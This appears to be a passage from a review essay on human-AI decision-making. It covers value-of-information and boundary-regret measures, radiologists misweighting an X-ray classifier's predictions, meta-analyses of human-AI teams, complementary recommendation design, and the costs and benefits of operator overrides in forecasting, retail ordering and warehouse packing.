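Guo, Wu and their colleagues applied the method to radiology reports from a Boston hospital. The task was to detect heart trouble, defined by two blood tests, from a chest X-ray. A rule-based program labeled each report "positive", "negative" or "uncertain". Each of five image models added at least 20% of the total available information value to the reports, and the reports added something to every model. Since the correct answers came from blood tests, the radiologists' contribution can't come from agreeing with other radiologists. It may have come from their skill at reading X-rays or from clinical notes, and the analysis does not separate the two.

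In another task, 5,524 people judged whether videos were deepfakes, first unaided and then with an AI's prediction. Their unaided answers captured about 15% of the available information value, and the AI's predictions captured about 65%. After people saw those predictions, their answers captured only about 30%. The AI made good use of flickering faces, which people largely missed. People relied more than the AI did on whether someone in the video had dark skin. The method assigns value to any feature that predicts the outcome in the data, including features an organisation would not want its operators to rely on.

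In an experiment with 421 people, researchers tested the measure in the other direction, to see how much an AI adds to people's judgment. Participants guessed the prices of 12 houses, then revised their guesses after seeing an AI's estimate. The researchers disguised two of the six facts about each house so people could make little sense of them. One AI used all six facts, with some noise added, and another used only the four that people could understand. The two were about equally accurate, but the first could add more to people's guesses.

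The better-informed AI reduced people's errors by 6.2 percentage points, compared with 6.0 for the other AI. This difference is well within what chance would produce (p = 0.56), although Guo and colleagues present it as support for their measure. When the screen highlighted the facts that gave the better-informed AI information people lacked, errors fell by 6.9 points, compared with 5.9 with an ordinary explanation of the AI's estimate. In this experiment, giving people an AI with complementary information was not enough, and they also needed to be shown where that information was.

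### When knowledge changes no action

To measure how much the operator's information matters for the action, Shah and colleagues use boundary regret, the loss from sticking with the model's action after the operator's signal is known. If a* is the best action given the AI's output alone, then

BR(H) = E[L(a*, ω) | A, H] − min over a of E[L(a, ω) | A, H]

For the patient with the pale patch, a* is to wait. If the patient has a cough, waiting is still best and the boundary regret is 0. If the patient has no cough, waiting has an expected loss of 1.29 and investigating 0.57, so the boundary regret is 0.71. The chance of no cough is 28%, so the average boundary regret is 0.20, which equals the value found earlier for knowing whether the patient has a cough.

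The two figures always agree. By Bayes' rule, the probabilities the operator might end up with average out to the one she started from (here 72% of 11% plus 28% of 43% makes 20%). The expected loss of a fixed action is linear in the probability, so the loss from keeping a*, averaged over everything she might observe, is the same as before she observed anything, 0.60. The other term averages to the expected loss when someone uses her signal optimally, 0.40, and the difference between the two is by definition the value of information.

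Boundary regret is never negative, so its average is zero only if it is zero for every observation the operator might make. A signal that never moves the probability across an action threshold therefore has no value for the decision, however much it improves the prediction. For the frail patient, both errors are equally bad, so the threshold is 50%. The chance of cancer is below that with or without a cough, so the doctor will wait either way and has no reason to ask about it. If a missed cancer is ten times as bad as a needless investigation, the threshold is about 9%, and the doctor will investigate either way. The cough is equally predictive of cancer in all three situations, but it has value only in the one where it can change the doctor's decision.

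Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem is a form of a classical result. Their contribution is to turn it into a score for each case and each operator, which an organisation can use to decide where to send its reviewers.

Knowledge that is worth nothing with one set of actions can become useful when another action is available. Suppose the frail patient's doctor could also order an early repeat scan, with a loss of 1 whether or not there is cancer. Waiting is still best when the probability of cancer is 20% or 11%, but the scan is better at 43%, so knowing about the cough is now worth 0.08. A signal that is worth nothing alone can also be useful in combination with another. In the rare-disease example, neither reader's flag can change the action without the other's, so a hospital that tested each flag separately could discard both and make the 39 errors that using them together would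 avoid.

### Three tests of boundary regret

Shah and colleagues first tested their estimates on simulated cases, where they could calculate the true values. When the operator's signal could change the best action, estimated and true boundary regret ranked the cases in much the same order (an average rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement). They then simulated a very informative signal in a setting where one safe action was always best. This signal improved predictions more than the first one had, but the method correctly gave it a value of zero in every case.

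Their main test used 500 chest X-rays, an image classifier and five radiologists. Each radiologist diagnosed five conditions, which gave 25 radiologist-condition pairs. The researchers treated the majority vote of the other four radiologists as the correct answer. They estimated how much each reading improved the classifier's prediction and how much boundary regret it produced, then calculated the rank correlation between the two. They repeated this under three reward schemes, keeping the classifier, radiologists and images the same.

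| Reward scheme | Action threshold | Average correlation | Pairings with any boundary regret | Sharp disagreements with no boundary regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both errors equally bad | 50% | +0.48 | 25 of 25 | 11% |
| Missed disease five times as bad | 17% | −0.05 | 25 of 25 | 28% |
| False alarm five times as bad | 83% | −0.11 | 7 of 25 | 97% |

The last column covers the tenth of images on which the radiologist and the classifier disagreed most. When false alarms and misses were equally bad, most of these disagreements changed the best action. When false alarms were five times as bad as misses, almost none did, because the classifier's estimates were rarely close to the 83% threshold.

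The fall from 25 pairings to 7 deserves more attention than the negative correlation of −0.11, which rests on those 7 alone. With six versions of the classifier and eight radiologists, the three averages were +0.47, +0.20 and −0.06. The middle figure changed sign, but expertise still correlated far more strongly with decision value when the costs of error were equal. The radiologists again saw only the images, and whether their expertise had any value for the decision depended on those costs.

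The remaining experiment used the same data to choose which images a radiologist should review when there is time for only some of them. The table shows the average gain in reward per image from reviewing 20% of the images rather than none. A correct answer earned 1 point, or 5 where the scheme gave it extra weight.

| Which images to review | Equal costs | Missed disease worse | False alarm worse |
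|---|---|---|---|
| Highest expected boundary regret | 0.164 | 0.191 | 0.003 |
| Closest to the action threshold | 0.144 | 0.189 | 0.003 |
| Largest expected improvement in prediction | 0.092 | 0.129 | 0.000 |
| Random choice | 0.076 | 0.109 | 0.001 |

Sending radiologists the images on which they were expected to improve the prediction most worked only slightly better than choosing images at random. Boundary regret did best with equal costs, where it beat the distance-to-threshold rule in 22 of the 25 pairings. But the distance rule achieved nearly 90% of that gain and needs no data on the radiologists. A hospital without such data could reasonably start with the cases closest to its threshold.

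### Why the value is hard to know and harder to realise

These formulas all require estimates of the probabilities before and after the operator's signal. Small errors matter most near a threshold, which is also where the operator's knowledge is most likely to be useful. In the simulations, Shah and colleagues distorted one of the two estimates by multiplying or dividing its odds by about 2.7. In the worst case, the method then gave a positive value in 51% of the cases where the true value was zero. Guo and colleagues had a similar problem with real data. Their estimates of the value of the same X-ray information were 0.076, 0.086 and 0.108, depending on which of three standard kinds of predictor they used.

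The losses assigned to each kind of error also have to be right. Shah and colleagues ranked images for review as if both errors were equally bad, then scored the results with a missed disease counted as five times as bad as the other error. When up to 20% of the images could be reviewed, this ranking selected none of the images that the correct losses would have selected. When half were reviewed, the average reward was 0.98, compared with 1.18 under the correct losses.

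Where people disagree about the losses, Guo and colleagues suggest repeating the calculation for every possible threshold. One of their five X-ray models added the most to the radiologists' reports at every threshold, so a hospital could choose that model without first settling how bad each error is. The hospital would still have to settle this before choosing which patients a doctor should review, because changing the threshold changes which cases are near it.

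Even a correct estimate is only a ceiling, since it assumes that someone uses the signal perfectly. For squared error and some similar measures of loss, Amin and colleagues prove that

realised gain = marginal value − penalty for misuse

They state this for a person who receives an AI's advice, but the same algebra applies to an AI's estimate that an operator revises. If the operator reports a probability of cancer and the loss is the squared error, learning whether the patient has a cough can reduce her expected loss by 0.020. An operator who hears that there is no cough should go from 20% to 43%. If she goes to 70% instead, she adds to her expected loss the squared distance between 70% and 43%, multiplied by the 28% chance that there is no cough, or 0.021. Her estimate is then slightly worse on average than if she had left the AI's 20% alone, even though the fact she learned was true and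 relevant and she revised in the right direction.

People gain much less from an AI's advice than they could. Guo and colleagues also analysed 34,783 judgements by 1,088 people who rated their confidence before and after seeing an AI's advice. The four tasks included recognising sarcasm and judging art. Ideal use of the advice would have cut the squared error by 0.09 to 0.18, depending on the task. The actual reductions were 0.01 to 0.06, or 12% to 37% of what was possible.

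## How operators combine AI advice with their own knowledge

Most of the AI tools that American regulators have approved for clinical decisions support the doctor's decision rather than make it for her. She has to combine the AI's output with her own knowledge, which means applying something like Bayes' rule in her head. In a large experiment, Agarwal and colleagues found that trained professionals do this badly.

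### An experiment with 227 radiologists

The researchers recruited 227 radiologists, most of them through companies that read scans remotely for American hospitals, and gave them the records of 324 past patients from Stanford. For each case, the radiologist saw the X-ray alone, with CheXpert's predictions, with the clinical history, or with both. Before starting, the radiologists learned how CheXpert had been built and how it compared with other radiologists, and looked at its output for 50 example patients.

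For each possible finding, such as an opacity in the lung, the radiologist gave a probability and said whether she would treat or follow up. Five chest specialists at another hospital judged every case using both the X-ray and the history. The researchers counted a finding as present if the specialists' average probability was above 50%. They measured a radiologist's error as the distance between her probability and this standard, and the average error was 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1.

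A radiologist who reads the same X-ray twice may remember what the AI predicted. One group of 33 radiologists therefore waited at least two weeks before reading the same patient's X-ray again. Most of the others saw each patient only once, and a third group read each case first without the AI and then with it. The three designs gave similar results.

Seeing the clinical history reduced radiologists' error by 4.0%. Seeing the AI's predictions did not significantly change it on average, although the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. The predictions did move their probabilities closer to the AI's, narrowing the gap by 18.3%. A formula that combined their unaided readings with the AI's predictions would have been more accurate than 86% of the radiologists.

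The gains and losses cancel out on average. Seeing the AI's prediction made radiologists more accurate when the AI was confident that a finding was absent, but less accurate when the probability it gave was in the middle of the range. Radiologists who had been unsure without the AI also became more accurate with it, while those who had been confident that nothing was wrong became less accurate.

The 4.0% effect is modest, and part of it may be spurious. The specialists who set the standard had read the same notes, so radiologists who saw the history may have agreed with them more often for that reason alone. Among patients with similar AI predictions, radiologists gave higher probabilities to those who had the finding. This is better evidence that they had something of their own to add, though it does not separate what they saw in the image from what they read in the notes.

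### Underweighting the AI and counting evidence twice

To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how radiologists revise their estimates. Let O(H) be the odds a radiologist gives without the AI and O(A, H) the odds she gives after seeing its output. The model is

log O(A, H) = b × log [P(A | ω=1) / P(A | ω=0)] + d × log O(H)

The weight b measures how strongly a radiologist responds to the AI, and d measures how far she keeps to her own view. An ideal reader has b = d = 1 and uses a different ratio, P(A | ω=1, H) / P(A | ω=0, H), which compares how likely the AI's output is with and without the finding among cases that look the same to her. The radiologists' estimated weights were b = 0.26 and d = 0.88, and the version of the model without H in the ratio fitted their behaviour much better than the versions with it.

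The low value of b means they gave the AI too little weight. Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of a finding at 20%, and among cases that look the same to her, the AI's output is nine times as likely with the finding as without it. She should raise her estimate to 69%, but with the estimated weights she raises it only to 34%.

Underweighting the AI's output wastes information, but it cannot explain why the AI made some readings worse, because a radiologist who moves in the right direction and stops short is still closer to the best estimate than when she started. The harm comes from leaving H out of the ratio, which means treating the AI's output as independent of her own reading.

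Suppose one patient in ten has the finding, the radiologist thinks this patient has a 60% chance of it, and the AI's output is 30%. The AI's output comes from the same X-ray, and for images that look this suspicious it may usually be much higher than 30%. If so, the output is evidence against the finding, and she should lower her estimate. If she instead treats it as separate evidence, she compares it with the usual 10% and raises her estimate, to 67% with the estimated weights. The real radiologists made this kind of mistake when the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%. They gave higher probabilities with it than without it, whereas an ideal reader would have given lower ones.

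The researchers then sorted the readings by how a radiologist who assumed independence would respond to the AI, compared with an ideal reader.

| Response if she assumes independence | Share of readings | Change in error after seeing the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Right direction, no larger than ideal | 25% | −0.095 |
| Right direction, larger than ideal | 52% | +0.032 |
| Wrong direction | 23% | +0.042 |

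Weighted by their shares, the three changes add up to almost zero, which is why the AI seemed to make no difference overall. Individually, 48% of the radiologists did better with the AI, but neither their experience nor their unaided accuracy reliably predicted who would benefit.

### Deciding who should see the AI's output

If radiologists misuse the AI's predictions, a hospital might do better to show the predictions only in some cases. Agarwal and colleagues worked out who should decide at each level of the AI's output: the AI alone, the radiologist alone, or the radiologist with the AI. They valued a radiologist's time at $10 per patient and estimated from the radiologists' own recommendations that a false alarm was about half as bad as a missed finding.

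For lung opacities, whether the radiologist or the AI should decide a case depends on the cost of a missed finding. If it is below about $100, the AI should decide almost every case. If it is very high, radiologists should decide 51% of cases, most of them without seeing the AI's prediction. The division of cases with the fewest errors would also save about $4.90 per patient in radiologists' time, compared with having them read every case unaided. The researchers conclude that radiologists and the AI should mostly decide separate cases.

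This advice follows from how the radiologists behaved in the experiment. If they combined the evidence correctly, the advice would be to show them the AI's prediction in every case they decide, and to send many more cases to a radiologist with the AI. The calculation also considers one finding at a time, though in practice a radiologist has to report on the whole image. And a radiologist who knows how the hospital divides the cases could infer that the AI was unsure about any case that arrives without a prediction.

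### How much double counting costs

Amin and colleagues study correlation neglect, the mistake of treating overlapping evidence as independent. In their model, an operator estimates a quantity, such as how severe an illness is, and the loss is the squared error. The evidence consists of many small cues that are equally informative and have independent errors. The operator averages the cues she has, and the AI outputs the average of the cues it has. The overlap λ is the share of the AI's cues that the operator also has.

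The precision of an estimate is 1 divided by its variance, so it grows in proportion to the number of cues. Let τ₀ be the precision of what everyone knows in advance, τ_H that of the operator's average and τ_A that of the AI's. The expected losses are

Operator alone: 1 / (τ₀ + τ_H)

Ideal combining: 1 / (τ₀ + τ_H + τ_N), where τ_N = (1 − λ)² / (1/τ_A − λ²/τ_H)

Double counting: 1/T + 2λτ_A/T², where T = τ₀ + τ_H + τ_A

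Here τ_N is the precision of the information in the AI's output that is new to the operator. An operator who double counts believes she has reached precision T. The term 2λτ_A/T² is the error added by the overlap she has failed to notice.

Suppose τ₀ is 1 and τ_H is 4, which could represent an operator with 40 cues. A weak AI has 10 cues (precision 1), and the operator already has 8 of them. A strong AI has 40 cues (precision 4), and she already has 20 of those.

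| Who decides | Weak AI, overlap 0.8 | Strong AI, overlap 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Operator alone | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| AI alone | 0.500 | 0.200 |
| Operator who combines ideally | 0.198 | 0.158 |
| Operator who double counts | 0.211 | 0.160 |
| Operator who double counts and underweights the AI | 0.198 | 0.173 |

An operator who double counts would do better without seeing the weak AI's output, because she gives it 17% of the weight in her final estimate when it should get only 5%. She gives the strong AI's output 44% when it should get 42%, so her mistake barely worsens her estimate.

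Even ideal combining with the weak AI lowers the operator's expected loss only from 0.200 to 0.198, partly because the AI averages two new cues with eight old ones. If she could see the two new cues separately, her expected loss would fall to 0.192. Amin and colleagues recommend designs that separate new from redundant information, and they suggest training AI systems to predict what operators miss.

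In the last row of the table, the operator gives the AI only 26% of the weight she would give an independent source, as Agarwal and colleagues' radiologists did. With the weak AI, this underweighting almost exactly cancels the harm from double counting. With the strong AI, it does more harm than double counting does. Telling operators to trust the AI more would therefore make decisions worse with the weak AI and better with the strong one. An organisation needs to know how much the AI's evidence overlaps with the operator's before it can advise operators how much to trust the AI.

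Amin and colleagues prove that an operator who double counts always benefits from the AI if the overlap is below one half. Above one half, she benefits only if

τ_A > (τ₀ + τ_H)(2λ − 1)

At an overlap of 0.8, the operator in the example does better with the AI than alone only if the AI's precision is above 3. Once its precision passes about 4.4, the AI alone does better than the two together. At an overlap of 0.5, the two together beat either one alone for any AI precision up to about 6.2, and above an overlap of 0.9 they never do.

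The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's cues that the operator also has, so it can be high even when she has a lot of private information. For example, a radiologist who has read the patient's notes has information that CheXpert lacks. But CheXpert's only evidence about the patient is an X-ray that she has also examined, so she may still count the same shadow twice. Under the model's assumptions, a more capable AI does not solve this problem if it draws on the same sources, because it gains cues the operator has and cues she lacks in roughly constant proportions.

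### When only people can see the photograph

The overlap is easier to control if researchers choose what information the person and the AI each see. In *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration*, Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2025) asked people recruited online to estimate the prices of 15 American houses. An AI model had learned from thousands of other listings, using the street, city, floor area and numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms. All participants saw these details, and about half also saw a photograph of each house, which the AI lacked. They made their own estimate first, then saw the AI's estimate and adjusted it as they thought best. The analysis covered 101 people.

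| Average error | Without photograph | With photograph |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | $251,282 | $200,510 |
| AI alone | $163,080 | $163,080 |
| People with the AI | $160,095 | $148,009 |

Only the people with photographs did significantly better than the AI alone. Photographs reduced the error by about $51,000 for people working alone but by only $12,000 for people working with the AI. Some of this difference is to be expected, because the AI's estimate already corrects many of the mistakes that a photograph would have prevented.

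Hemmer and colleagues also calculated how much the AI's average error would fall if someone always picked the closer of the person's and the AI's estimates. With photographs, it would fall by $61,970. Nobody could do this without knowing the prices, but the figure measures how much people could have contributed. People achieved $27,860 of this reduction, or 45%, on houses where their own estimate had been closer. They lost $12,789 by making other estimates worse, so the net reduction was $15,071. Without photographs, the possible reduction was smaller, and people achieved only 34% of it and lost nearly all of that. The photographs therefore gave people more to contribute and also seem to have helped them judge when to depart from the AI.

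A photograph is explicit information, and the AI lacked it only because the researchers withheld it. A current model could take it as an input. People's interpretation of the photograph may have been partly tacit, such as a sense that a street looks expensive, but the experiment does not separate such impressions from features anyone could list, such as a swimming pool.

In a second experiment, people and the AI had the same information but different strengths. The 144 participants identified objects in distorted pictures, each working with one of two AI models. One model had received ordinary training, and the other had learned to do well on pictures that people find hard. Both models were wrong on about 27% of the 15 pictures. People were wrong about 30% of the time alone, 25% with the ordinary model and 15% with the specialised one.

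They had no private facts about these pictures, but they apparently recognised the objects well enough to notice when the specialised model was wrong. This is closer to tacit skill than anything in the house-price task. The size of the gain is less certain, because the researchers chose the 15 pictures so that the two models had equal error rates and made different mistakes. On the full test set, the specialised model was wrong 34% of the time and the ordinary one 27%.

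### What hundreds of experiments show on average

Combinations of people and AI usually do worse than they did in these two experiments. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with an AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI.

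The losses were concentrated in tasks where people had to decide something rather than create something. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) gives an example in which people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI 69%. This would look like a success if the combination were compared only with people working alone. According to MIT Sloan, where Malone works, combinations were more likely to succeed when people were better than the AI at the task.

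Most of those experiments predate today's generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) describes a system in which AI agents find papers, extract the results and update the averages as new work appears. The October 2026 run covers 1,955 results from 420 papers, all on generative AI. As in the first analysis, people with the AI did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.35.

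The 0.35 figure is less reliable than the number of papers suggests. It rests on 54 experiments, because most of the others never tested the AI alone. Without the outliers, it falls to 0.20. The results also vary widely between experiments, and the researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work by hand. A hospital can't use an average over such different tasks to predict what will happen when its doctors know something the AI doesn't.

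Human-AI combinations did better in experiments where people and the AI handled different parts of a task. This fits Agarwal and colleagues' advice to divide cases between people and AI, though Vaccaro and colleagues warn that such comparisons between experiments do not establish causes. A person who handles a separate part of the work also has less need to weigh the AI's advice against her own judgment.

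Two other reviews are more favourable. One of them, *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalyses the 74 papers behind the 2024 results. Few of the experiments did much to help people learn, for example by telling them whether they had been right. Those that did tended to have better results. Explaining the AI's advice was associated with gains over the better of the human or the AI alone when people also received feedback, and with losses when they did not. This is plausible, because people can't learn when to doubt an AI if they never find out when it was wrong. But the pattern comes from comparing different experiments, and the reanalysis calls for experiments that vary feedback directly.

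*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* covers 140 studies up to October 2025, most of which reported benefits from combining clinicians with AI. But the studies defined success inconsistently and usually measured performance on a single task rather than patient outcomes. A benefit over unaided clinicians is also compatible with the results of Vaccaro and colleagues.

Whether people can converse with the AI or only receive its advice may also matter. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), the share of problems people solved was 16 to 24 percentage points higher when they could converse with an AI than when they worked alone, and they improved even on problems that the AI could not solve. In a second dataset, where people only received advice, they gained nothing on the cases that the AI got wrong, which are the cases where an operator's own knowledge would be most useful.

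Human and AI judgments together can be more accurate than either alone if nobody has to combine them mentally. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses in which pooled human and AI answers were more accurate than those of either group alone, because the two made different mistakes.

### Recommendations for cases where people are unsure

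Designers usually train an AI to give the recommendation that would be best if everyone followed it. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) argues that this is the wrong goal when a person makes the decision. A recommendation has an effect only if it changes the person's decision, so its value depends on which decisions it changes.

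Let Δ be the benefit of acting rather than not acting in a given case, such as hiring an applicant rather than rejecting him. If recommendations only ever move people towards the recommended action, then

average result = result of the person's own choices + E[Δ × 1(moved to act)] − E[Δ × 1(moved not to act)]

Here 1(…) equals 1 when the recommendation changes the decision in that direction and 0 otherwise. A designer deciding whether to recommend hiring a certain kind of applicant should therefore consider only the applicants of that kind whom the manager would reject without the recommendation and hire with it. Averaging over all applicants of that kind may lead to the opposite recommendation.

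McLaughlin and Spiess tested this with 1,083 people in an online hiring game. Each person decided whether to hire each of 25 imaginary applicants. Participants knew which job each applicant wanted, while the algorithm's only input was the applicant's personality type, labelled A to E. All the engineering applicants were good hires, as were 60% of the sales applicants and 40% of the communications applicants. Participants could consult a chart showing how job and personality related to ability. Someone who made the best use of either job or personality type alone would have been right 76% of the time.

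| Recommendations | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| None | 69.5% |
| Best guess for all applicants | 76.2% |
| Best guess for all applicants, silent when unsure | 78.8% |
| Best guess for sales and communications applicants | 81.6% |
| Best guess for sales and communications applicants, silent when unsure | 80.1% |

One algorithm gave the best guess for all applicants, and the other gave the best guess for sales and communications applicants. Their recommendations differed only for type E. The first algorithm recommended hiring type E applicants because at least half of them were good. But engineers raised that average, and participants already knew that engineers were good. Most of the other type E applicants were bad, so the second algorithm recommended rejecting everyone of that type. That advice was wrong for engineers, and anyone who followed it blindly would have done no better than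 with the first algorithm. However, participants frequently ignored it for engineers, and it improved their decisions about the applicants they were unsure of.

A perfectly rational person would have done best with the algorithm that targeted sales and communications applicants and gave no recommendation when uncertain, making one mistake in 25 decisions. Real participants using it made about five, and did no better than with the simpler version that always gave a recommendation. McLaughlin and Spiess suspect that people make worse decisions when advice is complicated.

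The designers' task was unusually easy because they knew exactly how job, personality and ability were related in the game. A real firm may have only records of past decisions and how they turned out. McLaughlin and Spiess show that if people are more likely to take advice where they decide badly on their own, the firm should train its algorithm on the mistakes in those records, not simply train it to predict who will be good.

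This approach depends on operators keeping to their own judgement when they have good reason to be sure. In the game, their private information was a plain fact, the job, and the chart showed them that every engineer was good. A radiologist has no similar chart to show her when her trained eye is reliable. In Agarwal and colleagues' study, radiologists became less accurate after seeing the AI's predictions in the cases where they had been confident that nothing was wrong.

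## When operators override the system

Most firms that use data-driven tools still let managers override them because the managers might have information the tool lacks, as Kesavan and Kushwaha observe in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues report that algorithms price the vast majority of products at the online retailer Zalando, while managers monitor the prices and can change them. Firms also worry that the tools will make absurd mistakes. In *Believing in Analytics*, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca mention a textbook that pricing software listed at $23 million, and thousands of products that went on sale for £0.01.

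An operator can usually override a system without giving it a reason, so her hunches, mistakes and preferences can all affect the decision.

### When discretion pays

Economists studied this trade-off long before AI by asking when a boss should delegate. In 1997 Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A boss who knows little about a matter tends to approve whatever an informed subordinate proposes, so the subordinate has real authority. Giving the subordinate formal authority too encourages him to find things out, but the boss must then accept choices that may suit the subordinate better than the firm. By the same reasoning, an operator who is allowed to override a system but knows nothing about the case leaves real authority with the system.

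The boss could instead ask the subordinate for his information and still make the decision. Wouter Dessein showed in 2002 why this can be worse than delegating. A subordinate with different aims will slant what he reports, the boss will discount it, and some of the information will be lost. Delegating uses all of the information but lets the subordinate's bias affect the decision, so it is better when that bias is small compared with the boss's uncertainty.

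Susan Athey, Kevin Bryan and Joshua Gans applied this reasoning to AI in 2020. In their model, an organisation gives authority either to an AI or to a person who must make an effort to learn which choice is best. An organisation that wants this effort has more reason to let the person decide. It may even prefer a less reliable AI, because a very reliable one leaves the person little reason to investigate.

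The simplest case needs only a few symbols. Suppose the loss is the squared distance between the action taken and the best action. Let m be the system's recommendation, h the correction that the operator's private information would justify, and n whatever nobody could have foreseen, so that the best action is m + h + n. The operator chooses m + h + b + e. Here b is her bias, which may come from optimism or from wanting something the organisation doesn't want, and e is her random error. If h, n and e average zero and are unrelated to one another, then

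Loss without discretion = Var(h) + Var(n)

Loss with discretion = b² + Var(e) + Var(n)

Discretion therefore pays when

Var(h) > b² + Var(e)

Her private information has to explain more of the variation in the best action than her bias and errors add.

A hypothetical buyer orders stock for a shop. In one week out of nine, she knows of an event that isn't in the system's data. It is equally likely to be a festival that will raise sales by 30 units or roadworks that will lower them by 30, so the variance of h is 900 ÷ 9 = 100. She orders 6 units too many on average, and her random errors have a variance of 49, or a standard deviation of 7 units. Her squared bias plus the variance of her errors is 36 + 49 = 85, which is less than 100, so the shop does slightly better if it lets her decide. If she ordered 8 units too many on average, the total would be 113 and the shop would do better to follow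 the system.

This comparison assumes that she orders her own figure every week, including the eight weeks in nine when she has no news.

| What the buyer does | Average squared error, leaving out n |
|---|---|
| Always follows the system | 100 |
| Orders her own figure every week | 85 |
| Goes halfway from the system's figure to her own every week | 46 |
| Orders her own figure only when she has news | 9 |

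Her information is very useful, but she loses most of its benefit by also overriding the system when she has none. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* suggests that people tend to behave like the buyer in the third row. They take a weighted average of their own prediction and the algorithm's, using the same weights whether or not they have valuable private information. As a result, this buyer adjusts the algorithm's prediction too little in the weeks when she has news and too much in all the others.

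### Sales forecasts

Planners who adjust sales forecasts face much the same problem. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) covers more than 60,000 forecasts from a drug maker, a food maker, a maker of cleaning products and a national retailer. In each company, software forecast each product's sales from its past sales. Forecasting, marketing, sales and production staff then met to agree on a final figure, using promotional plans, weather forecasts and news about customers. Most of this information was plain fact that the software did not use. The software was much simpler than a modern AI system, which could use a calendar of promotions as input.

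An earlier version of the study, *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), compares the errors before and after the planners' changes. Errors are percentages of actual sales.

| Planners' changes | Median error, before and after | Mean error, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, upward | 20.2%, 17.6% | 29.1%, 39.6% |
| Manufacturers, downward | 20.7%, 15.7% | 46.9%, 26.6% |
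| Retailer, upward | 21.2%, 43.2% | 32.1%, 64.9% |
| Retailer, downward | 25.0%, 20.9% | 40.9%, 28.5% |

Downward changes reduced both the typical error and the mean error. The manufacturers' upward changes slightly reduced the typical error but raised the mean. A forecast can be too low by at most 100% of sales but too high by any amount, so a few very optimistic forecasts can dominate the mean. The mean therefore penalizes upward changes somewhat more than downward ones.

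Larger changes were also more likely than smaller ones to be in the right direction. When the manufacturers' planners raised the software's forecast by less than the median amount, sales exceeded the original forecast only 55% of the time, barely better than chance. For larger increases, the figure was 74%. Small downward changes were in the right direction 63% of the time, and large ones 79%.

*Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007) explains the effect of size by the courage it takes to make a large change. A planner who gets one wrong may have to answer to senior managers, so she is likely to have good evidence for it. Planners seemed to make many small changes only to show that they were doing their job. A consultant told the researchers that people at forecast review meetings change more of the forecasts they see early on and approve the later ones unchanged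 when they are tired.

Fildes and Goodwin attribute the difference between upward and downward changes to optimism, which colleagues in sales and marketing encourage. The buyer's example shows how optimism could have this effect. When she has no news, her optimism puts her figure 6 units above the system's on average. If her random errors follow a bell curve, about 80% of these uninformed changes are upward. Only 7% of all her upward changes are then based on news, compared with 24% of her downward ones.

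On average, the manufacturers' planners reduced the mean error by 3.6 percentage points. Fildes and Goodwin calculate that the gain would have been over 20 points if the companies had banned upward changes, but that figure seems to cover only the downward changes. The figures in the table imply that cancelling the upward changes would have produced a gain of about 9 points, averaged over every forecast the planners changed. That is more than double what the companies achieved, but a company that knows about next month's promotion would still need to raise its forecast.

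Some of the planners' success may have come from the software's weakness. At the retailer, repeating the previous week's sales would have given a lower mean error than the software did, so planners could have improved on its forecasts without any private information. The manufacturers' downward changes are more convincing, because they brought the mean error down to 26.6%, well below the 41.4% that repeating the last month's sales would have given.

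The retailer's planners often raised a forecast to a level that demand would rarely exceed, so that the shops would not run out, rather than trying to predict the most likely sales. An accuracy score counts this as error, which helps explain why their upward changes look so bad. The planners were using value knowledge, a view about which mistake is worse, but it entered the decision in the form of a prediction. However, they had never worked out how much extra stock was worth holding, and other managers could easily have mistaken their figures for ordinary forecasts.

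Later research has been almost as critical of planners. *Information use in supply chain forecasting* cites several studies in which people used information inefficiently, and one in which their adjustments for promotions could make forecasts worse. Planners clearly have relevant information about promotions, so when these adjustments fail, they must be misjudging how large the effect will be.

### Stock orders and cardboard boxes

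Profit is a better test than accuracy if operators care about more than accuracy. Kesavan and Kushwaha report an experiment in which a retailer of replacement car parts let merchants override its data-driven tool. Their overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%.

The merchants' overrides increased profitability for products whose sales were still growing but reduced it for mature and declining ones. A likely reason is that a new part has a short sales record, which gives the tool little to learn from, while a merchant may know which cars are about to need it. For an old part, the record already contains most of what she knows. In terms of the discretion condition, Var(h) shrinks as the product ages, but her bias and errors don't necessarily shrink with it. The same merchant can therefore deserve discretion over newer parts but not older ones.

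Warehouse operators can have physical reasons to depart from a recommendation. At the Chinese company Alibaba, an algorithm prescribes which items go into which box and in what order, to fill each box as fully as possible. *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports that packers departed from the prescription for 5.8% of packages, which slowed packing.

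Sun and colleagues distinguish two kinds of deviation from the algorithm's instructions. In an information deviation, the packer finds a better solution by using information the algorithm lacks. For example, a packer may feel that a coat will compress further than its listed dimensions suggest. In a complexity deviation, the packer uses a bigger box because the prescribed arrangement is too awkward to carry out. This second kind of override adds no information about the package, but it shows that the algorithm didn't account for how hard its instructions were to follow.

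The researchers designed a new algorithm that takes packers' likely overrides into account, then randomly assigned orders to it or to the original. Among the packages the new algorithm targeted, the share that packers moved to a larger box fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, and average packing time fell by 4.5%. Alibaba benefited by learning from the pattern of its packers' overrides, without having to decide which individual ones were right.

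### Managers who overrule a hiring test

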